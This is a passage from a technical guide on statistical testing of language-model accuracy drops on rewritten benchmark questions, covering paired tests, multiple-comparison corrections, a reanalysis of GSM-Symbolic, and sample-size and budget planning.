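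Fagerland and colleagues note that if each pair forms its own two-by-two table, the Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard way to combine such tables, gives exactly the square of McNemar's statistic.

A mixed model also gives each template a difficulty, but treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one on the log-odds scale. It can then use templates that the tested model always or never solves to estimate how much difficulty varies, and it can predict results on new templates. However, it adds an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is doubtful for weak models. If the tested model has no chance on most templates and a fair chance on a few, the difficulties are far from normally distributed.

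Many mixed models also assume that the drop in log-odds is the same for every template. If the model memorised some originals and not others, that assumption is wrong, and the standard error will usually be too small for conclusions about new problems. Adding a separate random drop for each template fixes this in principle, but a test with three or four solved originals has too little data to estimate how much the drops vary.

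Generalised estimating equations are a third option. They model average accuracy and use the variation between groups to correct the standard error, so they don't require an assumed distribution of difficulties, but they do need many groups. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* used both this method and a bootstrap that resampled whole questions to compare its four models.

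### Fisher's exact test and repeated pairs

Fisher's exact test uses no normal approximation, but it assumes that all the questions are unrelated, which is not true of paired test sets. With 51 of 100 originals and 43 of 100 variants correct, it gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.32, compared with 0.077 for McNemar's exact test, which accounts for the pairing.

Extra variants cause the opposite error, making the p-value too small. Suppose each original had five variants that always gave the same result. The four additional variants would provide no information, but Fisher's p-value would fall from 0.32 to about 0.15 because the test would treat all 500 variants as independent observations.

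McNemar's test goes wrong in the same way if an evaluator pairs the original with each of its variants. The 12 losses and 4 gains would become 60 and 20, and the p-value would fall from 0.077 to about 0.00001.

This may explain why a bootstrap interval and a McNemar p-value disagree in *TEMPER*, a study of emotional wording. Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 mathematics and science problems in six emotional tones, such as disgust and joy, without changing the quantities, and reported accuracy drops of 2 to 10 points. They give both statistics for 14 of their 18 models. On 200 problems from ARC-Challenge, a science test, Llama-3B's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 76.4%. The bootstrap interval for the drop is −0.5 to 8.5 points, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, but the reported McNemar p-value is 0.002.

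McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. A paired interval also gets all its information about the direction of the drop from those pairs, and the two methods usually agree closely on the same data. The greater power of McNemar's test, which Dokme and colleagues give as the reason for the difference, therefore can't be the main one.

The most likely explanation is that the test counted the six rewrites of each problem as separate pairs, for 1,200 pairs instead of 200. On 200 problems, a drop of 4.1 points is a net loss of about eight, and the smallest possible p-value from McNemar's exact two-sided test is 0.008, when there are eight losses and no gains. Qwen-72B's drop of 3 points is a net loss of six problems, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, but the reported value is below 0.001.

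This barely affects the main conclusion. The bootstrap intervals exclude zero for 13 of the 14 models on GSM8K's grade-school problems and for 12 of the 14 on ARC-Challenge. Only Llama-3B's result on ARC-Challenge changes from significant to non-significant.

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*. They ran a robot with and without a corrective program in 324 simulated scenes per task, three times each. They warn that McNemar's test treats the 972 resulting pairs as independent, so its p-values may be too small. They rely instead on a bootstrap that resamples scenes and keeps each scene's three repeats together.

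Another solution is to reduce each problem to one number before testing. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) does this when a problem's answers repeat across its tests. It counts each problem once and applies a sign-flip test to the differences.

### Sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests

A sign-flip test starts from the observed drop in each template, dᵢ. If these drops are distributed symmetrically around zero when there is no true change in accuracy, a drop of 0.4 is then as likely as a rise of 0.4. Reversing the sign of any dᵢ therefore gives an equally likely set of results. With n templates, the signs can form 2ⁿ patterns, and the two-sided p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

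*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses this test to compare two ways of giving a model feedback on code. It checks every pattern when there are 20 tasks or fewer, and draws 100,000 random patterns for 36 tasks. It repeats each comparison with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks and also assumes symmetry.

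With one variant per original, the sign-flip test is identical to McNemar's exact test. Its symmetry assumption holds because each drop can only be −1, 0 or 1, and a loss is as likely as a gain if accuracy has not changed.

With one original and many variants, the symmetry disappears. The original scores 0 or 1, while the average over the variants can take many values and varies much less. *Position* (2025), which tested seven models on 20 rewordings of each question, found much smaller error bars on the reworded questions for this reason. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each version of a template and there are many variants, the observed drop is about 0.8 when it solves the original and about −0.2 when it fails. The drop averages zero over many attempts, but a drop of −0.8 practically never occurs.

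The Wilcoxon test can turn this into a false discovery. In 100 such templates, a typical result is 20 drops of 0.8 and 80 rises of 0.2, which average to zero. The 80 small rises receive ranks 1 to 80, which add up to 3,240, while the 20 large drops receive ranks 81 to 100, for a total of 1,810. The p-value is about 0.01, so the test shows a significant rise even though the model's accuracy didn't change. More templates make this worse, because the test becomes more sensitive to the asymmetry.

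The sign-flip test handles that example correctly because it uses the average, but it can fail when there are few templates. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any version of ten templates, each with 50 variants. It will fail all ten originals 35% of the time. When it does, it will nearly always have solved at least one variant of every template, so all ten observed drops will be negative and the two-sided p-value will be 2/1,024, or 0.002. More than a third of such tests would show a highly significant rise when nothing had changed. The one-against-many test avoids this problem. If the model solved five of the 50 variants in each template, that test would give a probability of (46/51)^10, or 0.36, that it would fail all ten originals.

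With hundreds of templates, the average drop is approximately normal and the asymmetry has little effect on the sign-flip test. With few templates or a weak model, the better options are the one-against-many test and McNemar's mid-p test on one randomly chosen variant per original.

### Detecting very small drops

McNemar's test can detect very small changes when there are enough discordant pairs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used it to test whether more efficient ways of running a model, such as quantisation (storing the model's numbers with fewer bits), make it less accurate. They gave each model and its optimised version the same questions, up to 25,282 from six benchmarks.

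They use the exact one-sided test because they want to detect only losses. This halves the p-value whenever there are more losses than gains. An evaluator of rewritten questions could make the same choice, but only before seeing the results, and would then have to treat any rise as non-significant. In the 12-against-4 example, the one-sided exact test would give a p-value of 0.038, making the drop significant.

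Kübler and colleagues first repeated the evaluation in four ways that should not change accuracy, such as running the same model on different hardware. Rounding errors still changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The changes went in both directions about equally, and the test correctly detected no degradation in any of the four cases.

When part of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's working memory was stored at lower precision, 1,241 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but the one-sided p-value from a paired test is 0.00002. If the two accuracies were treated as independent, the drop would be 1.8 standard errors and the p-value about 0.04.

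They combine the six benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up all losses and all gains and applies McNemar's test to the totals. It works best when the drop affects every benchmark.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a drop and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce one as strong. It works best when only one benchmark is affected.
- Fisher's method, which is unrelated to Fisher's exact test, combines the separate p-values through the sum of their logarithms.

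The three tests can disagree considerably. An 8-bit version of the same Llama model had 577 losses and 549 gains. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, while the other two gave 0.014 and 0.013, respectively. Most of the evidence came from one set of science questions, with 17 losses and 4 gains, and the pooled test diluted it with thousands of other answers. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. In theory this allows a false-positive rate of up to 15%, though in their simulations it was usually lower.

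Pooling and Fisher's method both assume that the benchmarks contain different questions, so neither would be valid for combining PutnamGAP's five kinds of variant, which share the same originals. If a model was lucky on the originals, all five comparisons would show a drop.

Another of their recommendations doesn't suit rewritten questions either. They suggest running the original model ten times and removing questions that give the same result every time, because these are unlikely to produce a discordant pair. This saves computing time when both models answer identical questions. But a model that has memorised an original question will solve it every time and may well fail the variant. Removing such questions would hide the memorisation that the variants are meant to reveal.

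### Testing many models

With a 5% threshold, each test of a model that hasn't changed has up to a 5% chance of a false positive. If 18 unchanged models were tested independently, each with exactly a 5% chance, there would be a 60% chance of at least one false positive.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 18 models, the threshold becomes 0.0028, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, regardless of how the tests are related. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many drops. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

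The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of n p-values is at most 0.05k/n, and counts the k smallest as significant. The method suits a survey of many models, where a few errors are tolerable. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, which is plausible for models that answer the same questions.

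These corrections make significance hardest to reach for weak models. At a threshold of 0.0028, a model must solve at least ten originals and none of their variants to reach significance on McNemar's exact two-sided test, compared with six at a threshold of 0.05. A model that solved only eight originals could not reach significance, but counting its test would make the threshold stricter for every other model. Tarone's version of the Bonferroni correction leaves out tests whose smallest possible p-value is too high to be significant, so no significant results are lost.

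Hao and colleagues ran McNemar's test for each of their 90 comparisons on PutnamGAP and starred every drop with a p-value below 0.1. If rewriting changed nothing and the p-values were uncorrected, the expected number of stars would be at most nine. At least 60 drops had stars, so chance cannot account for the overall pattern.

Individual stars are less reliable. The evidence that new numbers lower accuracy is strong, with p-values below 0.01 for at least 16 of the 18 models. The evidence for descriptive variable names is weak in every individual model. Four models have stars, but none has a p-value below 0.01, so none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 18 models.

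A correction also changes some of the results of Kübler and colleagues. By their rule, eight of the 13 optimised models in their main results were significantly worse. Six of these have pooled p-values below 0.0001 and easily remain significant after a correction for 13 models and three tests. The other two, the 8-bit Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter model, do not. The 70-billion-parameter model, with a drop of 0.3 points and a pooled p-value of 0.025, is their example of how small a drop the method can detect.

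A test can also treat the models as the sample. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compares scores on original and reworded questions using McNemar's test for each model and a Wilcoxon test across models. In Putnam-AXIOM, 18 models scored lower on the variants, one scored higher and two tied. A sign test that treats the 19 untied results as independent gives a two-sided p-value of 0.00008. But all these models answered the same 100 templates, and several belong to the same family. If those variants happened to be harder than the originals, most of the models' scores would drop together.

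To test whether models in general do worse on rewritten problems, an evaluator can average each template's drop in accuracy over all the models and run one test on those averages. This test needs no correction for the number of models, and it accounts for the models sharing the same questions. It doesn't show which models did worse, so claims about particular models still need separate tests.

Evaluators can also report uncorrected results and state which conclusions a correction would change, as Sheng and colleagues do. They write that their main effect, a 13.5-point rise in one robot task, would remain significant after correction, but several borderline results from their comparisons of design choices would not.

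## GSM-Symbolic: how the evidence for a drop changed under reanalysis

The published GSM-Symbolic scores show evidence of a drop in 20 of 25 models under one analysis and in 3 of the same 25 under another. A rerun on the same questions shows evidence of a drop in 8 of 20 models under one analysis and in only one under another. The average drop was between 5 and 6 points in both the published scores and the rerun, so the counts differ mainly because the analysts allowed for different amounts of noise.

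### The yardstick in the 2024 paper

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked their 100 original questions at random from the GSM8K test set. They arranged the 5,000 variants in 50 sets, each with one variant of every original, so each model has one baseline score and 50 variant scores. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, solved 88% of the originals and an average of 82.1% of the variants. Its 50 variant scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so its baseline was 1.7 standard deviations above their mean.

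GSM-Symbolic reports that, for 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original questions is more than one standard deviation from the centre of the distribution of scores on the variants, frequently on the high side. It suggests contamination as one explanation. In its results table, 20 of the 21 models are above the centre and one, Llama3-8B, is far below it. The average drop is 5.1 points. Three models scored higher on the variants than on the originals, although the introduction describes a drop in all models.

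One standard deviation is a lenient threshold because the baseline is also noisy, and this comparison does not assess that noise. If the originals were ordinary versions of their templates, the baseline would behave like a 51st variant score, and about one in six such scores would be that far above the centre of the variant scores. Twenty of the 25 models had baselines that high, which is far more than one in six, but all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be easy versions, most of the baselines would be too high.

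The spread of the variant scores also can't be used to estimate how the baseline would change with a different 100 questions, since every set uses the same templates. The 100 original questions do seem typical of GSM8K, because the 25 models' accuracy on them averages only 0.6 points higher than on all 1,319 test questions.

In a revised version, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of the 50 variant scores with the baseline as if the baseline were exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, that average has a standard error of 0.5 points, so a difference equal to one question in the original set would be significant. The baseline has a standard error of 3.2 points, which the test ignores. It isn't surprising that nearly all the models showed a significant difference.

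GSM-Symbolic also treats the variation in accuracy between its 50 test sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and its best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. That gap is typical of 50 draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The standard deviation would be even larger, 3.8 points, for a model with an independent 82.1% chance of solving each of 100 questions.

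### A reanalysis of the published scores

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalysed these scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They calculated a Wilson interval for each baseline score. For Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 88 out of 100, the interval runs from 80.2% to 93.0% and includes the model's accuracy on the variants.

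The reanalysis then compared each model's two accuracies with Fisher's exact test. Only four of the 25 models differed significantly at the 5% level. Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8B did better.

Ivanova and colleagues do not state how many variants they counted in the test, but their results suggest they counted all 5,000. Phi-2, which they list as significant, solved 53% of the originals and 41.4% of the variants. The two-sided p-value for that drop is about 0.02 with 5,000 variants but would be about 0.12 with 100, too high for Phi-2 to be listed. The fit isn't perfect, because 5,000 variants should also give Gemma2-9B a significant one-sided result (p ≈ 0.03), and they list only Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and Mistral.

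If they did use all 5,000, treating related variants as unrelated makes the test understate the noise, while ignoring the pairing makes it overstate the noise.

The published standard deviations suggest that the second error is larger, at least for conclusions about these 100 problems. Phi-2's variant scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, whereas unrelated questions would give 4.9. If the original questions are ordinary versions of their templates, Phi-2's drop is therefore 3.2 standard errors instead of 2.3. By the same calculation, nine of the 25 models have a drop of more than 1.96 standard errors and one has a rise that large, so the Fisher tests probably missed some real drops.

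The tests had low power. If a model's true accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, a test with 100 originals and 5,000 variants would detect the drop less than a quarter of the time. The 21 non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that those models did as well on the variants as on the originals.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested seven models together, chosen to be roughly independent, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest recent model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. Seven differences can have only 128 patterns of signs, so these p-values correspond to 6 and 10 patterns out of 128. The two results are practically the same, although only one is below 0.05. Both depend on the same 100 originals.

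In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a model should solve every renamed version of a problem if it truly understands the problem, and fail every version if it doesn't. A pupil who can do all the primary-school questions on a test and none of the secondary-school ones gets the same score every time, so the usual binomial noise would not apply. They show that Gemma2-9B instead solves some renamed versions of a problem and fails others.

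This is good evidence that the model is inconsistent, but inconsistency can leave average accuracy unchanged. The argument also concerns an ideal reasoner. To judge whether a real model's accuracy dropped, an analyst has to allow for the model's noise.

### A rerun with a result for every question

Neither side in this exchange published a paired test, which needs the result for each question. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez obtained those results for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* by rerunning 20 of the open-weight models on the same original questions and variants. They left out the four OpenAI models because of cost and technical constraints, and Phi-3-small because they could not run it on their hardware.

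The reanalysis fitted a mixed model to each language model's answers, with a separate baseline difficulty for every template and one odds ratio for the effect of rewriting. Its uncertainty intervals come from resampling whole templates 2,000 times and refitting the mixed model each time, so they also reflect how much the effect of rewriting varies between templates.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. The first version of the paper reported significant changes in 10 because it used a single fit for each model and assumed that the estimate was normally distributed. The two extra models were Gemma2-2B, whose fit had not converged properly, and Llama3-8B-Instruct, whose p-value rose to 0.078 with resampling. Długosz and colleagues changed the method after they noticed failed fits and reviewers asked for further checks.

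After Holm's correction for 20 models, only Phi-2's drop remains significant. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 39.7%, and rewriting the questions reduced its odds of a correct answer to about a quarter of what they were.

The number of models with a significant drop, whether eight or one, understates how widespread the drop was. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The 2024 figures give an average drop of 5.9 points for the same models. Even the 12 models without a significant result lost an average of 2.7 points. The 20-model average is better supported than any individual drop except Phi-2's, but it still depends on one set of original questions.

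Individual models changed much more between the two studies. The next table shows the four models with significant Fisher tests, with accuracies in percentages and drops in points:

| Model | Originals, 2024 | Variants, 2024 | Drop, 2024 | Originals, rerun | Variants, rerun | Drop, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 50 | 25.6 | 24.4 | 48 | 47.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 61 | 74.6 | −13.6 | 55 | 47.4 | 7.6 |
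| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.6 | 60 | 39.7 | 20.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 11.5 | 36 | 27.5 | 8.5 |

The largest drop reported in 2024 almost disappeared, and the largest rise became a drop. Długosz and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the downloadable versions of the models had changed. A copying error in the 2024 table could also explain it. In that table, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version have the same variant accuracy (25.6%) and standard deviation (3.25), although their baselines are 50% and 33%. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version also match on both figures, as do three other pairs of Gemma models. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely on 5,000 questions. If the figures for Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B are wrong, two of the four significant Fisher test results, including the only significant rise, are unsupported.

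The rerun also gives estimates for the weakest models:

| Model | Originals | Variants | Drop in points | Odds ratio (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 | 0.63 (0.26 to 2.10) | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2B | 19% | 12.0% | 7.0 | 0.42 (0.22 to 0.91) | 0.03 |
| Gemma2-2B | 24% | 20.9% | 3.1 | 0.73 (0.39 to 1.41) | 0.32 |

For Gemma-2B-it, the interval runs from a loss of three-quarters of the odds of a correct answer to a doubling. It is this wide because the model answered only 10 originals correctly, even though it answered 374 variants correctly. The estimate for Gemma2-2B is less reliable than its interval suggests, because only 1,207 of its 2,000 resamples produced a clean fit and Długosz and colleagues discarded the rest. Gemma-2B has a clear drop when tested alone, but its p-value rises to 0.44 after the correction for 20 models.

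### Larger numbers in the variants

Even a real drop could come from harder arithmetic rather than from models having memorised the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores stayed much closer to the baseline when they changed only the names than when they changed the numbers. This could happen if models recalled the original numbers, but also if they made more mistakes with larger numbers.

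The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as an example produces larger numbers than the original question. In the original, a child has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it can't generate the original, even though they describe checking that the original values satisfy every condition.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much larger numbers might lower accuracy by measuring how often two models made mistakes in additions of different lengths. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation covered one template, so it shows that larger numbers could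 explain a drop but not how much of the overall drop they explain.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the models are nearly perfect at arithmetic with numbers of this size. They extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9B-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small gap grows when a problem needs several calculations. If it takes four, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would account for 2.3 points of the model's 7.9-point drop in 2024.

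Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in all the original questions with those in all the variants. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. This means that the share of numbers below some threshold is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals. The reported p-value is below 0.001, though the test treats numbers from the same template as independent.

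They then added a measure of number size to the mixed model: the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, which grows by about one for each extra digit. The table shows the odds ratio for rewriting before and after this adjustment, for the eight models with a significant drop:

| Model | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after | P-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | <0.001 |
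| Gemma2-9B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Four models still show a significant drop, but only Phi-2's remains significant after a correction for eight tests. Długosz and colleagues conclude that number size accounts for the significance of the drop in the other four models. This is convincing for Phi-3.5-mini, whose estimated effect shrank by about half on the log-odds scale. Gemma-2B's estimate hardly changed, and it lost significance mostly because the adjusted estimate is less certain. The measure of number size is also crude, since it ignores fractions and the difficulty of the operations.

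They also ran these eight models with four other prompts. Two changed the wording of the worked examples, and two asked for a short Python program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The average drop was 9.2 points with the original prompt, between 3 and 4 points with the reworded ones, and close to zero with the Python ones (a rise of 0.4 points with one and a drop of 1.3 with the other).

Some of this decline is regression to the mean, because Długosz and colleagues chose the eight models for their significant drops with the first prompt. Running all 20 models with every prompt would have avoided the problem. Selection doesn't explain why the drop was smaller with programs than with reworded examples, since both were new measurements of the same models. Arithmetic is a plausible reason, although writing a program also changes how a model approaches a problem.

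A more direct test varies only the size of the numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) uses templates for 250 GSM8K questions to generate 1,000 variants of each with numbers from 1 to 99 and another 1,000 with numbers up to 9,999. Average accuracy across six models was 87% on the original questions, 68% on the variants with small numbers and 36% on those with large numbers.

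Yang and colleagues had a language model replace the numbers in each wrong solution with variables. If the resulting formula was right, they counted a calculation error, and otherwise a reasoning error. When the problems used large numbers instead of small ones, calculation errors rose from 18% to 45% of all solutions, and reasoning errors from 14% to 19%. Larger numbers seem to disrupt the choice of steps as well as the arithmetic, which makes it harder to treat reasoning and arithmetic as separate explanations.

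The 19-point drop from originals to small numbers is less informative. The 250 questions came from GSM8K's training set, which developers are free to train on, so memorisation may have raised accuracy on the originals. The large numbers are also well above those in GSM-Symbolic, so the results don't show how much of the GSM-Symbolic drop comes from number size.

Later templates can at least avoid the mismatch. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 100 templates in 15 languages and automatically checked that each one reproduces its original when given the original values. They also reviewed the templates that a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, got wrong. They reworded one question that asked how much more likely one result of a dice roll was than another, because the answer could be a ratio or a difference.

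### Irrelevant clauses

The evidence for a drop was much stronger when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% on the original problems to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 96% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 85% to 18%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem that lacked the extra clause did not restore accuracy for most of the models they tested this way.

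Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for every model. In both groups of seven, the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.016, the smallest possible with seven models. Even Gemma-2B had a significant drop, from 11% to 4.7%. (With only 100 variants its p-value would have been about 0.19, which is another sign that the Fisher tests used all 5,000.)

Noise is therefore not a serious explanation for these drops. The remaining question is whether the added clauses were irrelevant. In one problem, a customer buys ten loaves and ten muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. Two OpenAI models left the donated items out of the comparison. That is wrong according to the answer key, but a careful reader might wonder why the question mentions the donation.

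A replication in March 2026 tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, the drops in accuracy were similar to those in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and found only 117 questions where it could not. On those, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero.

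With 117 questions, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 2 points even if the questions are unrelated. The replication is therefore strong evidence against a 32-point drop, the size measured for GPT-4o in 2024, but it can't rule out a drop of 2 or 3 points.

The filter is a larger worry because it may remove the hardest questions along with the unfair ones, if GPT-5.5 tends to label a clause ambiguous when it would mislead a language model. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were still not significant. But both judges were language models, and their labels often differed on individual clauses. People who had not seen the models' answers would have been better judges.

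The 2024 questions may also have contained fewer ambiguous clauses than the new ones. One published example gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks how much a customer should pay now. o1-preview reduced every price by 10%, which no reasonable reading of the question supports. Without the original questions, nobody outside the team can count how many clauses were ambiguous, like the one about the donated loaves.

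## How many questions a comparison needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can estimate whether it is likely to detect a drop of a given size. For pairs of one original and one variant, the estimate requires the true drop, D, and the discordant share, f, which is the share of pairs in which the model solves exactly one of the two questions.

### Sample size for paired answers

For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs is

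n = (1.96 × √f + 0.84 × √(f − D²))² / D²

In a test of n question pairs, f is the fraction of pairs where the model gets exactly one question right. If accuracy hasn't changed, the observed drop has a standard error of √(f/n) and must exceed 1.96 times that to be significant. If the true drop is D, the standard error is √((f − D²)/n), and the test detects the drop 80% of the time when D exceeds the significance threshold by 0.84 of these standard errors.

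With 15% discordant pairs, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 470 pairs. The table gives other cases, rounded to the nearest five:

| Discordant share | 2-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 155 | impossible |
| 10% | 1,960 | 310 | 75 |
| 15% | 2,940 | 470 | 115 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 625 | 155 |
| 30% | 5,885 | 940 | 235 |

One cell is impossible because a drop can't be larger than the discordant share. If the evaluator chose a one-sided test in advance, the 470 pairs would fall to about 370. The exact version of McNemar's test needs more pairs than the formula gives. Fagerland and colleagues calculated that detecting a 25-point difference took an average of 49 pairs with the exact test and 43 with the mid-p test.

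The discordant share is the harder input to guess. When Hao and colleagues renamed variables in easy algebra problems, the share was 7% with one kind of name and 9% with another. Without such data, an evaluator can calculate limits from the two expected accuracies, a₁ and a₂. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, the share lies between |a₁ − a₂| and a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂, the value for independent results. For a weak model whose accuracy falls from 6% to 3%, the limits are 3% and 8.6%, so detecting the drop would take between 260 and 750 pairs.

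*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends calculating power for a range of plausible values. It advises against calculating power afterwards from the observed drop, because the result only restates the p-value.

### The smallest detectable drop

If the number of pairs is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest drop, in points, that a test can detect with 80% power:

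| Pairs | 10% discordant | 15% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | none | none | 26.9 |
| 52 | none | 14.7 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

"None" means that power would stay below 80% even if every discordant pair were a loss. With 52 pairs, at least 14% must be discordant for any drop to be detectable. If a model solves 6% of the originals and at most 6% of the variants, no more than 12% of its pairs can be discordant.

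When each original has several variants, the number of templates needed is 7.85 times the variance of a single template's observed drop, divided by D². In the earlier Beta(4,1) example, detecting a 5-point drop would require about 840 templates with one variant each, 500 with five, or 420 with an unlimited number.

Miller gives a similar formula for comparing two models that answer each question several times. In an example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

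### Dividing a fixed budget

The best way to divide a budget depends on how much more a new template costs than a new variant. Let Cₜ be the cost of a template, including one run of its original, and Cᵥ the cost of generating, running and grading one variant. With m templates and r variants of each, the budget is m(Cₜ + rCᵥ). The variance of the drop is (A + B/r)/m, where B/r is the noise that extra variants reduce and A is everything else. Multiplying the two gives

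budget × variance = ACₜ + BCᵥ + rACᵥ + BCₜ/r

Only the last two terms depend on r, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of variants per template is therefore

r = √((Cₜ/Cᵥ) × (B/A))

Medical researchers use the same rule to decide how many patients to recruit from each clinic, as *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes.

Suppose a template costs $25, a variant costs $1 and the budget is $3,000. In the Beta example A and B are equal, so the best number is √25, or 5:

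| Variants per template | Templates | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 107 | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 85 | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 40 | 5.8 points |

Three to ten variants per template are nearly as good as five, so rough estimates of the effort involved are enough. Fifty variants per template would be worse than one. The best number is lower if the true drop varies a lot between templates, as it would for a model that memorised some originals. It is also lower if the scripts already exist and a new template needs only one more run. In that case, one variant of each original would be best if A and B are equal.

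Repeated runs come out of the same budget. If the evaluator ran each original five times instead of once, at $1 a run, the budget would cover 88 templates with five variants each. The standard error would fall from 4.0 to 2.5 points if all the noise came from random decoding, but would rise to 4.3 if the model always gave the same answer to a given question. A small pilot with two runs per question would show which case is closer to the truth.

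Adding questions usually improves an estimate of a single model's accuracy more than repeating runs does. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports that running every MMLU question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned allocation of the same number of calls.

A few repeats can still be worthwhile because they show how consistent the model is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had a benchmark of 880 coding tasks, with five planned runs of each, and a budget of 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then used the disagreements between the two runs to calculate the interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, it was narrower on average than the interval from 1,100 randomly chosen runs, with a median reduction of 31%. The interval is for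 the average over the 4,400 planned runs, so it doesn't include uncertainty about new tasks.

An evaluator can also decide during the test where to use the remaining runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough. In nine validation settings, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. The tool samples more cautiously as accuracy approaches zero, where a string of failures can make an estimate look more precise than it is. This method differs from stopping as soon as an ordinary p-value falls below 0.05, which, as Card and colleagues warn, lets anyone who keeps collecting data eventually get a significant result.

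### When there are no more originals

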